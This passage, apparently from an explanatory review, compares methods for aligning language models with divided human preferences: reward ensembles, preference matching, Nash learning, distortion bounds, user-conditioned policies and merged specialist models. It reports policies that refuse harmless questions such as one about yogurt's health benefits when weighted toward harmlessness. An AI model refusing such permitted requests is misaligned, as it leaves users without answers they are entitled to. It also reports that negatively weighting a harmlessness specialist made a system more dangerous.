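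Halpern and colleagues see some advantage in leaving out extreme rewards, which might endorse behavior that most people would reject. They prove that developers can remove rewards that disagree with the population far more often than the best possible reward does, with a limited loss of calibration. But they measure extremeness by how often a reward disagrees with other people, which doesn't distinguish a dangerous view from a harmless minority taste.

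### Training the ensemble in stages

Optimizing all the reward models and their weights together would be expensive, so the researchers add one model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on soft labels, using squared error instead of the usual logistic loss.
2. For each pair, calculate the residual, which is the share of annotators who preferred a minus the share the current ensemble predicts.
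3. Train a new reward model so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) comes as close as possible to the residual.
4. Add the new model and recalculate all the weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough models or the error on held-out data stops falling.

Step 3 can work even though a residual can be negative and σ can't. If training shows each pair in both orders, the best value of σ is one half plus the residual, provided that this lies between zero and one. So when the ensemble underestimates the support for a, the new model will lean toward a. The paper describes these steps as a heuristic, and they aren't guaranteed to find the best ensemble.

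The researchers trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries, and measured the squared error on new prompts. They compared the ensembles with a single reward model that always picks the majority's answer, which is the best any model limited to all-or-nothing choices can do. This benchmark has a squared error of (1 − p)², where p is the majority's share. On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat it, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

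A model that can predict probabilities between 0 and 100 percent can easily beat this benchmark. When 75 percent of annotators agree on a pair, the benchmark predicts 100 percent, which gives a squared error of 0.0625. A single Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of log 3 predicts 75 percent and has no error.

Even a constant prediction of 50 percent for every pair can beat the benchmark. Its squared error is (p − ½)², and subtracting this from the benchmark's (1 − p)² leaves 0.75 − p. The constant prediction therefore does better whenever the average majority share is below 75 percent. By the averages given earlier, this applies to MultiPref and narrowly to HelpSteer2, although tied votes may distort the MultiPref figure. A model could then beat the benchmark on these two datasets without any knowledge of the answers. Beating it is more informative on PersonalLLM and particularly on the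 Reddit summaries, where the average majority share was highest.

The benchmark is too strict in one respect: it uses the held-out votes to determine each majority, which no real reward model could do. Halpern and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is with the probabilities of one Bradley–Terry model trained on the same soft labels. The first model in each ensemble would almost provide this comparison, since it learns to match the vote shares through the logistic function, but the evaluation uses only the order of its scores.

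The researchers defend all-or-nothing votes on the grounds that, as β approaches zero, a policy trained on one reward almost always chooses the higher-scoring of two answers, even if the reward model recorded a narrow split. An ensemble of such policies can still give different answers. If eight equally weighted rewards split six to two in favor of a, a system that picked one of their policies at random would produce b about a quarter of the time. The ensemble therefore has an advantage under strong optimization, though raising β for a single policy could also let it sometimes produce b.

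The eight reward models each ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and their rankings agreed only partly. The rankings were most similar for the Reddit summaries. But in the published examples, the top answers differ mostly in tone, length and emphasis, so this ensemble would offer people different styles more than different points of view. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, for example, all five of the reward models shown selected a cautious, neutral answer.

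As the best-of-three choices showed, pairwise shares don't determine how many people like each answer best. Halpern and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfectly calibrated ensemble might therefore never select an answer that is some people's first choice.

### When the policy keeps only one answer

A policy trained on a single reward can still give varied answers. The best policy under the KL penalty is the starting policy multiplied by exp(r / β) and rescaled, which has the same form as a Bayesian posterior. The starting policy corresponds to the prior, and exp(r / β) to the likelihood. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises exp(r) to the tenth power, which is like counting the same evidence ten times.

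Suppose that the starting policy produces answers a and b equally often, and that a's reward is higher by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.5 percent of annotators prefer a. The trained policy also produces answer a 52.5 percent of the time at β = 1, but 73 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.995 percent at β = 0.01. A gap this small could easily be an error in the reward model, so chance may determine which answer the policy keeps producing.

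*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. It also identifies a bias that doesn't depend on strong optimization. If the starting policy produces response a 90 percent of the time and 75 percent of annotators prefer response b, then at β = 1 the trained policy still produces a 75 percent of the time. The reward model has learned the preference correctly, but the starting policy's higher initial probability of a outweighs it.

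The paper's remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over answers. In its simplest form, the objective is expected reward plus entropy, and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. This policy produces each of two answers in proportion to how often it is preferred under the Bradley–Terry model, regardless of the starting policy.

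Removing the starting policy creates a new problem, because nearly all possible strings of text are nonsense. If there were one good answer and a million nonsense answers, and the good answer's reward were 10 higher than each of the others, it would still get only about 2 percent of the probability. The paper therefore also develops a conditional version of preference matching for language models.

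Soft Preference Learning, from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), keeps some influence from the starting policy. The KL penalty combines two demands, that the policy should spread its probability widely and that it should produce answers the starting policy considers likely. The method gives them separate weights:

expected r + α · entropy(π) + β · average of log(starting policy(answer))

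The best policy is then proportional to starting policy(answer)^(β/α) · exp(r(answer) / α). Setting α equal to β brings back the standard method. With α = 1 and a much smaller β, the policy comes close to the annotators' preference shares but still avoids text that the starting policy would almost never produce. For the example in which 75 percent of annotators prefer b and the starting policy favors a by nine to one, the methods give these results:

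| Method | How often the policy produces b |
|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 25% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 99.98% |
| Preference matching | 75% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 71% |

Soft Preference Learning worked best with α between β and 1. The paper reports that answer quality begins to fall at high temperatures, where the policy is more random. Exact proportionality may therefore reduce quality too much, even for developers who want it.

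Other methods control variety in similar ways. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy directly on the comparisons and uses a parameter α to control variety. At α = 1, the policy's relative probabilities for two answers match the preference share, and as α approaches zero the policy becomes deterministic. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) looks for the most varied policy that meets a minimum quality standard. If quality means average reward, that policy is again proportional to an exponential of the reward, and the standard determines how sharply it favors high-scoring answers.

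All these remedies use a single reward, so they can preserve only the information in it. They would preserve careless votes along with sincere ones. If a quarter of the annotators chose a faulty proof by mistake, a policy that matched their votes would produce that proof a quarter of the time.

Random variety also doesn't match answers to the people who want them. If 75 percent of users prefer a and 25 percent prefer b, a policy that produces the answers in those proportions gives users their preferred answer 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if it always produces a. Users in the minority get b 25 percent of the time instead of never, but the majority's chance of getting a falls by the same 25 percentage points. Serving both groups well would require giving the policy some information about who is asking.

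## What one model can still achieve

A policy with no information about who is asking has to use the same response probabilities for everyone, but some policies still serve a divided population much better than others. The best one depends on how developers weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and on how much they can learn from the votes about the size of each.

### Maximizing average reward

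The utilitarian choice is to maximize the average reward across all users. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy has the same form as for a single reward r, except that each answer's average reward replaces r.

Shirali and colleagues argue that developers who learn from comparisons have little alternative to averaging the groups' rewards. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted votes, so a rule that combines the groups' rewards for an answer into one number should rank the answers the same way before and after. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, which rules out max-min training. The plain average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

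The proof covers only rules that evaluate each answer separately. Minimizing the largest regret requires comparing each answer with a group's best one, so the proof doesn't rule it out. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

One of their examples shows how far the average can be from what standard training finds. Three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

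| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.498 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.503 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.498 |

A single reward model fitted to these groups' votes narrowly ranks the medium summary first, while the average reward ranks it last. If the starting policy produces all three summaries equally often and β = 0.1, the standard policy writes a medium summary 36 percent of the time, and the average-reward policy does so 2 percent.

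Unlike the Borda score, the average reward also doesn't depend on which other answers are candidates. Using rewards estimated from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda order for 306 of 1,519 questions and the winner for 136.

### What the votes have to reveal

Anonymous votes don't determine the average reward. In an earlier example, a minority's strong preference made response a's average reward 0.2 higher than response b's, but a got only 47 percent of the votes. Under DPO's preference model, a gap of 0.2 would produce a 55 percent share, so a model trained with DPO on the 47 percent share would rank b above a.

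If the data contain pairs of votes by the same person, developers can partly correct this. Let d be the average reward gap and V the variance of the gap across people. The corrected formula is

predicted share = σ(d) + (α / 2) · σ″(d) · V

Here σ″ measures the curvature of the logistic function. It is negative when d is positive, so disagreement moves the predicted share toward 50 percent. To estimate V, developers train a second model on the linked votes to predict how often one person would make the same choice twice. The derivation sets α to 1. In the example, V is about 3.4 and the prediction falls from 55 to 51 percent, which is closer to 47 percent but still wrongly above 50. This may be why values of α above 1 worked better in the paper's simulations.

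Developers can find the groups' average reward gap exactly if they have richer data, in which one member of each group judges every pair of responses. Suppose two equally large groups have reward gaps of 3 and −1 between responses a and b. Both members choose a 25.6 percent of the time, and both choose b 3.5 percent of the time. The ratio of these rates is 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2, the sum of the two gaps. Developers can therefore recover the average gap of 1 by keeping only the unanimous pairs and multiplying the gap in the DPO loss by the number of groups.

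In this example the method discards 71 percent of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss of this type that reliably finds the best policy must ignore the pairs on which groups disagree. If ten groups were all indifferent between two answers, their votes would be unanimous in only one round out of 512 on average.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The ordinary reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and the new one on 93.9 percent. For policies, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 percent. But the comparison favored the new method, because the researchers repeatedly drew votes from all three groups until the votes agreed, while they used only a single vote for each ordinary label.

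An approach that uses fewer resources is to train a reward model for each group, average their scores, relabel the comparisons with the averages and train one policy on the relabeled comparisons. Serving everyone with one policy may therefore still require several reward models during training.

### Average against worst case

The averages in the summary example don't show how unevenly the average-reward policy treats the groups. When β is small, the policy writes short and long summaries about half the time each. The first two groups then get an expected reward of 2, and the third group gets almost nothing. A policy that always wrote medium summaries would give every group a reward of 1.

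A lemma by Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describes this kind of trade-off. Suppose one policy scores Δ higher than another for most preferences, but Δ lower for a fraction ε of them that are at least as hard to serve. The difference between the two averages is

(1 − ε) · Δ − ε · Δ = (1 − 2ε) · Δ

Average training therefore selects the first policy whenever ε is less than one half. Worst-case training selects the second, because the first policy's lowest score is Δ lower. In the summary example, ε is one third and Δ is 1, so the first policy raises the average by one third but lowers the worst-off group's score from 1 to 0.

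The lemma doesn't justify worst-case training in general, because under that objective a tiny loss for the worst-off 1 percent outweighs a large gain for the other 99 percent. Worst-case training looks best when the people with the lowest scores have a lot to lose and their scores aren't low just because of an arbitrary zero point.

In Lee and colleagues' own application, a preference is a weighting of objectives, such as 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful, stated in the policy's prompt. An adversary chooses which weightings the policy trains on. It starts with an even spread and gradually shifts toward the weightings on which the current policy scores lowest. It never concentrates on a single worst weighting, because training would then swing from one weighting to another as the worst one changed.

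Of the three fixed ways of drawing weightings tested against the adversary, drawing mostly balanced ones worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness. The adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs. However, it selects weightings with low scores rather than those with room to improve, so it could use training time on weightings for which no policy could score well.

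### Letting two policies compete

Nash learning from human feedback avoids scoring answers individually. Developers keep the pairwise preference shares and define the majority margin

M(a, b) = P(a over b) − P(b over a)

Two policies play a game in which each produces an answer and the payoff is the margin between the two answers. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many answers, and social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. A language model has too many possible answers to list all the margins in a table, so developers use a pairwise preference model and have the policy compete against versions of itself.

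The earlier three-answer cycle is small enough to solve by hand. There a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one, which is a margin of 1/3. Let the policy produce the answers with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. Its expected margins against opponents that always give the same answer are:

- against a: (p_c − p_b) / 3
- against b: (p_a − p_c) / 3
- against c: (p_b − p_a) / 3

None of these margins may be negative, so p_c ≥ p_b ≥ p_a ≥ p_c, and all three probabilities must be one third. The margin against an opponent that mixes its answers is an average of these margins, so that opponent can't win either. A single reward model, by contrast, would leave the starting policy unchanged, even if that policy produced answer a 90 percent of the time.

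When the margins differ, the Nash policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier cycle with a 40 percent and a 60 percent group, the pairwise majorities were 55, 55 and 53 percent, and the Nash policy produces a, b and c with probabilities of about 40, 21 and 40 percent. These probabilities don't match the groups' sizes. The smaller group likes a best and the larger group likes c best, but b still gets about a fifth of the probability.

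If one answer beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always produces it. In the story-feedback example, 55 percent of annotators preferred blunt criticism to both alternatives. Any policy that sometimes gave another answer would lose on average to one that was always blunt, so the Nash policy is always blunt. The other 45 percent never get the mixed or the kind answer, whereas the single reward model favored the mixed one. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy randomizes among answers exactly when no answer beats all the others, and that it then chooses among at least three. They describe this as preserving minority preferences, but the policy protects a minority only when no answer beats all the others.

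Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, without a KL penalty, the result of Nash training can change as abruptly as it does when training on a single reward. With two answers, the policy switches completely from one to the other as soon as the majority does. A penalty makes the change gradual. If the starting policy produces answers *a* and *b* equally often, a fraction p of people prefer *a*, and the penalty has strength β, the trained Nash policy produces *a* exp((p − ½) / β) times as often as *b*. For p = 0.75 and β = 0.1, it produces *a* 92 percent of the time. How often it produces the minority's preferred answer then depends on the penalty, as it does with a single reward.

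### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare these methods by the average utility they provide. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a person with utilities u(a) and u(b) chooses a over b with probability σ(η · (u(a) − u(b))). The sharpness η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At η = 5, someone who values a at 1 and b at 0 chooses a 99.3 percent of the time.

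A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of its policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that some population gets only a quarter of what it could have had. The bounds assume unlimited votes and are approximate for large η:

| Method | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
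|---|---|---|
| Single reward (RLHF or DPO) | between η and η² / 4 | at least exponential in η, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | η / 2 | η / 2 |
| Any method, one vote per person | at least η / 2 | at least η / 2 |

The exact form of the η / 2 bound is

(η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and 5.00 at η = 10. It may seem odd that sharper choices make things worse. When η is small, a vote share is almost proportional to the gap in utility, so averaging votes comes close to averaging utilities. When η is large, people nearly always choose the answer they prefer, and the votes no longer show by how much.

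No method can do better, again because the votes can hide groups with different preferences. Suppose η = 5, and 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50 to 50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, two and a half times the 0.08 of any other, but the votes don't identify it, so with many answers to choose from, every method will usually miss it.

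Nash learning achieves the bound because its policy at least ties with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Two policies can tie in votes and still differ in average utility, but the curvature of the logistic function limits the difference. For a single reward, the proof has to compare the winner with the other candidates first and the best answer afterwards, so the same factor appears twice. The η / 2 limit still applies to both methods when each person casts more than one vote, though a method that used the links between a person's votes might avoid it.

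Training with the exponential loss and a KL penalty can favor a much worse option, but only in an unusual population. Suppose η = 10 and nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons involve c, which nearly always wins. However, b gets slightly more votes against c than a does, mostly from its rare supporters. If c appears in comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, the reward model scores b above a. When the starting policy almost never produces c, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy from moving to c. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward b, although a is worth 500 times as much on average.

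This failure depends on a huge mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the starting policy produces. Developers often draw the comparisons from the starting policy, and for that case Gölz and colleagues proved only that the distortion can reach about η. Their exponential result is a good reason to avoid comparison data from very different models, but it isn't evidence that ordinary preference training loses nearly this much.

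A method with a better guarantee also doesn't do better for every population. In the cycle with a 40 percent and a 60 percent group, the average rewards of answers a, b and c are 3.2, 2.2 and 1.2. The single reward model ranks answer a first, so optimizing it without a KL penalty gives the best answer. The Nash policy spreads its probability over all three answers and gets an average reward of 2.2, or 69 percent of the best. Its guarantee here, where η is 8, is only 25 percent.

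### Giving each opinion its share

The simplest way to make each group's favorite answer appear in proportion to the group's size is to pick a person at random and give the answer that person likes best, a rule social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Neither a high average nor a Nash equilibrium ensures this proportionality. Under random dictatorship, no group gains by misrepresenting its opinion, because naming a false favorite only makes its real favorite less likely to appear.

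Pairwise shares are not enough to carry it out. Half the population might rank three answers abc and the other half cba, or half might rank them bac and the other half cab. Every pairwise share is 50 percent in both cases, but b is nobody's favorite in the first case and half the population's favorite in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore aim for approximate proportionality. Their method works out how the population could be divided by favorite answer, given the votes, then chooses a policy close to those possible divisions. The policy produces each answer with a probability of at least a certain fraction of the share of people who like it best, and that fraction depends on the population. The method also limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group can make the policy produce its favorite every time only if it makes up the whole population. The paper proves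 that neither the Borda rule nor Nash learning meets even weak versions of these two requirements.

Sometimes the votes are enough to work out exactly what share of people favors each answer. Anyone whose favorite is A votes for A in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed the lowest share of votes A gets in any comparison. In the story-feedback example, this gives limits of 55 percent for blunt criticism, 45 percent for the mixed answer and zero for pure praise. Since the limits add up to 100 percent, they must be the true shares, and a proportional policy would give blunt criticism 55 percent of the time and the mixed answer 45 percent.

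This is the only rule so far that gives both groups in that example some of what they want most. But it counts only first choices, so it guarantees nothing for an answer that everybody ranks second. The theory also assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and votes by it, so careless votes can look like real support. The paper includes a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportionality toward the majority winner, for developers who want some of each.

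### Telling the model who is asking

All these compromises become easier if the policy is given a description of the user. Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two answers, and each type gets a utility of 1 from its own answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that ignores the type gives an average utility of one half, while a policy that uses the type to choose the answer gives 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this example to show that one policy conditioned on the user's type can beat every policy that ignores it.

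The gain depends on how much the description reveals about preferences. If it reveals nothing, averaging the policy over all descriptions gives a fixed policy that is just as good, so the earlier limit of η / 2 still applies. A conditioned network needs the relevant description both in training and in use, whereas a mixture of reward models can sometimes find groups that nobody recorded.

Users also belong to several groups at once. A 60-year-old nurse is in one group by age and another by occupation but can get only one answer at a time. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies. Brodkey and colleagues' method instead trains one policy so that, within every listed group, no fixed policy is much preferred to it. One vote per user is enough. The total number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is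 inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group has 1 percent of users, the method needs ten times as many votes as it would if the group had 10 percent.

Each group then gets the η / 2 guarantee of Nash learning, and a stronger one if its members agree. Suppose one fixed policy gives a group's members an average utility 0.02 below what they would get from their individual favorites. At η = 5 and with plenty of votes, the trained policy's average utility is at most another 0.03 lower. If the members disagree strongly, only the η / 2 guarantee applies, and a minority inside the group can still be poorly served.

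The researchers tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice was on average 1.28 times as good as an ordinary Nash policy and 1.08 times as good as the conditioned one. The tastes are real, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training a language model to write different answers for different people.

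Lee and colleagues give a theoretical condition under which one conditioned network can replace a set of separate ones. A single set of parameters must come within a small error of the best separate policy for every weighting. Such a network is also nearly optimal for the worst case, so the conflict between average and worst-case training almost disappears. Whether a real network has this capacity is an empirical question.

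LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. In the table, coverage measures the size of the range of combined scores a method reaches, and the lowest reward is the method's result under its worst weighting. Each cell lists the harmless/helpful result first and the humor/helpful result second.

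| Method | Coverage | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|
| One model, weights in the prompt, adversarial training | 10.6 / 8.9 | 0.76 / 1.08 |
| Two experts merged (better of two methods) | 9.5 / 7.0 | 0.41 / 0.67 |
| One model, weights built into its layers | 7.7 / 4.5 | 0.32 / 0.20 |
| One model, fine-tuned on target scores | 6.6 / 4.5 | 0.02 / −0.05 |

Lee and colleagues also report that the prompted model matched or exceeded eleven policies trained separately, one per weighting, with 9 GPU hours of training instead of 102. In principle, a separate policy can always do at least as well on its own weighting, so where the shared model did better, the separate policies probably fell short of their best possible performance. The result still suggests that, for two objectives, sharing one network sacrifices little performance.

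The weights in the prompt changed how the model answered a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. It gave a plain list when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licenses and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. A model trained on one pair of objectives also adjusted its answers when the prompt named the other pair, over a range four to five times as wide as the original model's.

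Conditioning didn't always work this well. The researchers could not get an earlier method, which also puts the weights in the prompt but trains with DPO, to produce different answers for different weights. They suspect the method needs a starting model whose outputs already vary along the objectives. Their own model gave nearly identical summaries whatever the weights when they combined a general quality score for summaries with one for faithfulness. Those two reward models ranked summaries almost independently, so there was little conflict between them to trade off.

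All these scores come from reward models, and no users judged whether they got what they had asked for. On a second dataset, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when most of the weight was on harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a different harmlessness model gave them low ones. Users who ask such a system for harmless answers therefore get whatever its reward model scores as harmless, including useless refusals.

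## Specialist models and how they are combined

Developers can train a separate policy, or specialist, for each group or value instead of telling one policy who is asking. To get a single answer from several specialists, they can route each prompt or user to one specialist, draw one at random, mix the specialists' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), or average the specialists' parameters. The same specialists can give very different answers depending on which method is used.

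### Combining a concise and a detailed specialist

Suppose two specialists are identical except that after each sentence, the concise one has a 50 percent chance of ending its answer and the detailed one has a 5 percent chance. The table shows what they produce separately and when combined with equal weights.

| Method | Average length in sentences | Answers over ten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the concise specialist | 2.0 | 0.1% |
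| Route to the detailed specialist | 20.0 | 60% |
| Draw one specialist for each answer | 11.0 | 30% |
| Average the next-token probabilities | 3.6 | 4% |
| Multiply the next-token probabilities | 5.4 | 13% |
| Average the parameters, if only the final layer differs | 5.4 | 13% |

Routing gives people what they want if the router correctly identifies which group they belong to. If it is often wrong, a compromise may be better. Suppose an answer from the right specialist is worth 1 to a user, an answer from the wrong one is worth 0, and a medium-length compromise is worth 0.7 to everybody. Routing then beats the compromise only if the router is right more than 70 percent of the time.

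Drawing a specialist at random for each answer doesn't produce a compromise. Half the answers are typically short and half long, so the average length of 11 sentences describes neither half well. A user who asks the same question twice has a 50% chance of getting a different specialist the second time.

Averaging the specialists' next-token probabilities is equivalent to picking a specialist at random for each token. The concise specialist can therefore be picked partway through a long answer and end it, which is why the average answer length falls to 3.6 sentences. The multiplied version raises each probability to the power of its specialist's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to one. This is equivalent to averaging the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities.

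If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters also averages their logits, so the last two rows are the same. If they differ in earlier layers, the result of averaging their parameters is much harder to predict.

### When mixing recreates the compromise

Suppose each specialist k has the best policy for its own reward r_k, and all specialists share a starting policy and a β. Multiplying their probabilities for whole answers, with weights w_k, gives

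Π_k π_k(answer)^(w_k) ∝ starting policy(answer) · exp(Σ_k w_k · r_k(answer) / β)

Developers would get the same policy by averaging the rewards and training one model. If the weights are the group shares, combining the specialists produces the compromise that training them separately was meant to avoid.

In the earlier example, 80 percent of people prefer a and 20 percent prefer b, each group by a reward gap of 2. At β = 0.1, each specialist almost always produces its own group's favorite. Choosing a specialist at random in proportion to group share therefore produces b 20 percent of the time. Multiplying the specialists' probabilities, with the group shares as exponents, produces b about six times in a million.

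Mixing makes more sense when each user chooses the weights, because the combined policy is still an average but reflects one person's preferences. In the running example, a weight of 25 percent on the concise specialist gives answers of about 10 sentences, and a weight of 90 percent gives answers of about 2.3 sentences. Each user can set this weight without changing anyone else's answers.

Developers can't multiply the probabilities of all possible answers, so they multiply the probabilities at each token instead, which is only an approximation. In the running example, multiplying the probabilities of whole answers would give an average length of 3.2 sentences, while multiplying at every token gives 5.4.

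### Mixing probabilities as the answer is written

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the multiplied version and calls it multi-objective decoding. At every step, the method picks the token with the highest combined probability, whereas the running example draws tokens at random. The specialists can differ in size, but they must divide text into the same tokens.

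Multi-objective decoding combined 7-billion-parameter specialists trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on all three, it achieved an overall reward 12.8 percent higher than averaging the specialists' parameters. It did worse than a policy retrained on the weighted reward when the objectives were harmlessness and humor, but generally better than retraining when the objectives were the quality and faithfulness of summaries. The retrained policies had the same training settings as the individual specialists, so the comparison was reasonably fair for any one choice of weights. Retraining takes more training runs when users choose different weights, since eleven weightings of two objectives require eleven runs instead of two.

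These scores come from reward models rather than from people. Another experiment used standard tests to evaluate a mix of three existing models: a 7-billion-parameter model for coding and two 13-billion-parameter models trained on preference data.

| Model or weights | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety specialist | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 |
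| General-quality specialist | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general quality | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 |

Shi and colleagues emphasize that the last mix beat the coding specialist by 8 to 33 percent on these tests and also produced less toxic text. But the coding specialist was by far the weakest of the three at mathematics, and both other specialists beat the mix in that subject. The equal-weight mix was worse at coding than any of its components. A mix can therefore lose a skill that every specialist has to some degree, but it can also outperform them all, as both mixes did on the reasoning test.

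The weights can also be negative, as long as they add up to one. Giving the harmlessness specialist a negative weight made a safety-trained system more dangerous. The system's harmlessness score fell from −8.3 at a weight of 0 to −14.9 at a weight of −4. Developers who let users choose the weights would therefore need to restrict the choices.

### Averaging parameters

Rewarded Soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the specialists' parameters:

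merged parameters = Σ_k w_k · parameters of specialist k

Averaging the specialists' parameters produces a single model that needs no more memory or computation than one specialist. Earlier work found that such merged models performed competitively, but Shi and colleagues prove that for some specialists, no average of the parameters gives the best policy for the averaged reward. Even when one does, the right merging weights may differ from the user's preference weights.

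One reason averaging specialists' parameters can fail is that different parameters can produce the same behavior. Parts of a transformer multiply two sets of parameters together. If one specialist has the values 2 and 3 and another has −2 and −3, both products are 6. Averaging the values gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0. Merging two specialists that behave identically can therefore produce a model that behaves differently from both. Specialists that start from the same model and change little are less likely to end up with opposite signs, which is probably why merging often works.

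Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained six specialists for the same instructions that Chakraborty and colleagues later used, such as "concise" and "very informative". GPT-4 simulated the annotators. A user picked one instruction for each of three qualities (level of expertise, amount of information and style), and the method merged the three matching specialists. A concise specialist could therefore be merged with a friendly one, but never with a very informative one. As a result, the experiment tests whether compatible preferences combine well but provides little evidence about averaging opposite ones.

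The main alternative to merging specialists was a single policy given the three instructions in its prompt. The researchers compared the two methods on 50 prompts with all eight combinations of instructions. GPT-4 preferred the merged specialists in 53 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties, while human judges preferred the single policy in 56 percent. With 400 independent comparisons, these figures would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The true uncertainty is larger because ties don't count and each prompt appears eight times, so neither result shows which method is better. The researchers used the same 50 prompts to choose which versions of the policies to test, which may have inflated the scores.

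Each training run made one pass through the same 10,000 prompts, so the six specialists together received more training than the single policy. The human result is therefore more notable than the GPT-4 result, because it suggests that a single prompted policy can compete with a set of specialists.

Jang and colleagues recommend merging mainly because it scales better. With n qualities and two options for each, there are 2^n combinations but only 2n specialists. Ten qualities would give 1,024 combinations and 20 specialists. To add two new styles, the researchers trained two more specialists but retrained the prompted policy on all sixteen combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged specialists in 59 percent of comparisons.

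This advantage would be smaller if a prompted policy could handle combinations missing from its training data. Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this, since their model adjusted to objectives it had not been trained on.

### Training branches to be mergeable

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* that how well merging works depends at least as much on how developers train the specialists as on how they merge them. The researchers trained their specialists on example answers rather than preference comparisons, so the study provides direct evidence about merging but not about conflicting preferences.

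One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, was first trained only on mathematics and another only on code. When the two were merged, accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics test, fell from about 85 percent to below 50 percent as the weight on the coding specialist rose. No intermediate weight matched both the mathematics specialist at mathematics and the coding specialist at code. Two branches were then trained on mixed data, one with 70 percent mathematics and 30 percent code and the other with the reverse. Merges of these branches did well on both subjects over a wide range of weights.

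Part of the decline came from the coding specialist rather than from merging. It scored only 54 percent on MATH-500 by itself, so any merge that gave it nearly all the weight would score about the same. The weights also matter a great deal. When the researchers searched for the best weights to merge specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions, simple averaging scored 83.1 percent on MATH-500, close to the mathematics specialist's 84.4 percent. Mixed branches seem to make merging less sensitive to the weights, and they help most with following instructions.

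In another experiment, closer to the case of the concise and detailed specialists, one specialist learned to answer directly and the other learned to write out long reasoning first. The prompt specified which was required. When these specialists were merged, the two kinds of prompt produced answers of similar length, so the merged model had largely stopped responding to the instruction. Merging branches that had each been trained on both kinds of answer produced models that gave short or long answers as requested.

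This merge probably worked better because each mixed branch had learned to use the instruction in the prompt, so it didn't have to combine two models that ignored it. A single model trained on the mixed data also kept the two kinds of answer apart, so most of the improvement over the failed merge didn't require several models. Compared with the single model, the full merging method used fewer tokens when asked for direct answers and was at least as accurate when asked to reason.

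The full method alternates between training and merging:

1. Train one branch for each objective, starting from the current shared model.
2. Merge the branches with many different weights and test each merge on every objective.
3. Make the merge with the best average score the next shared model.
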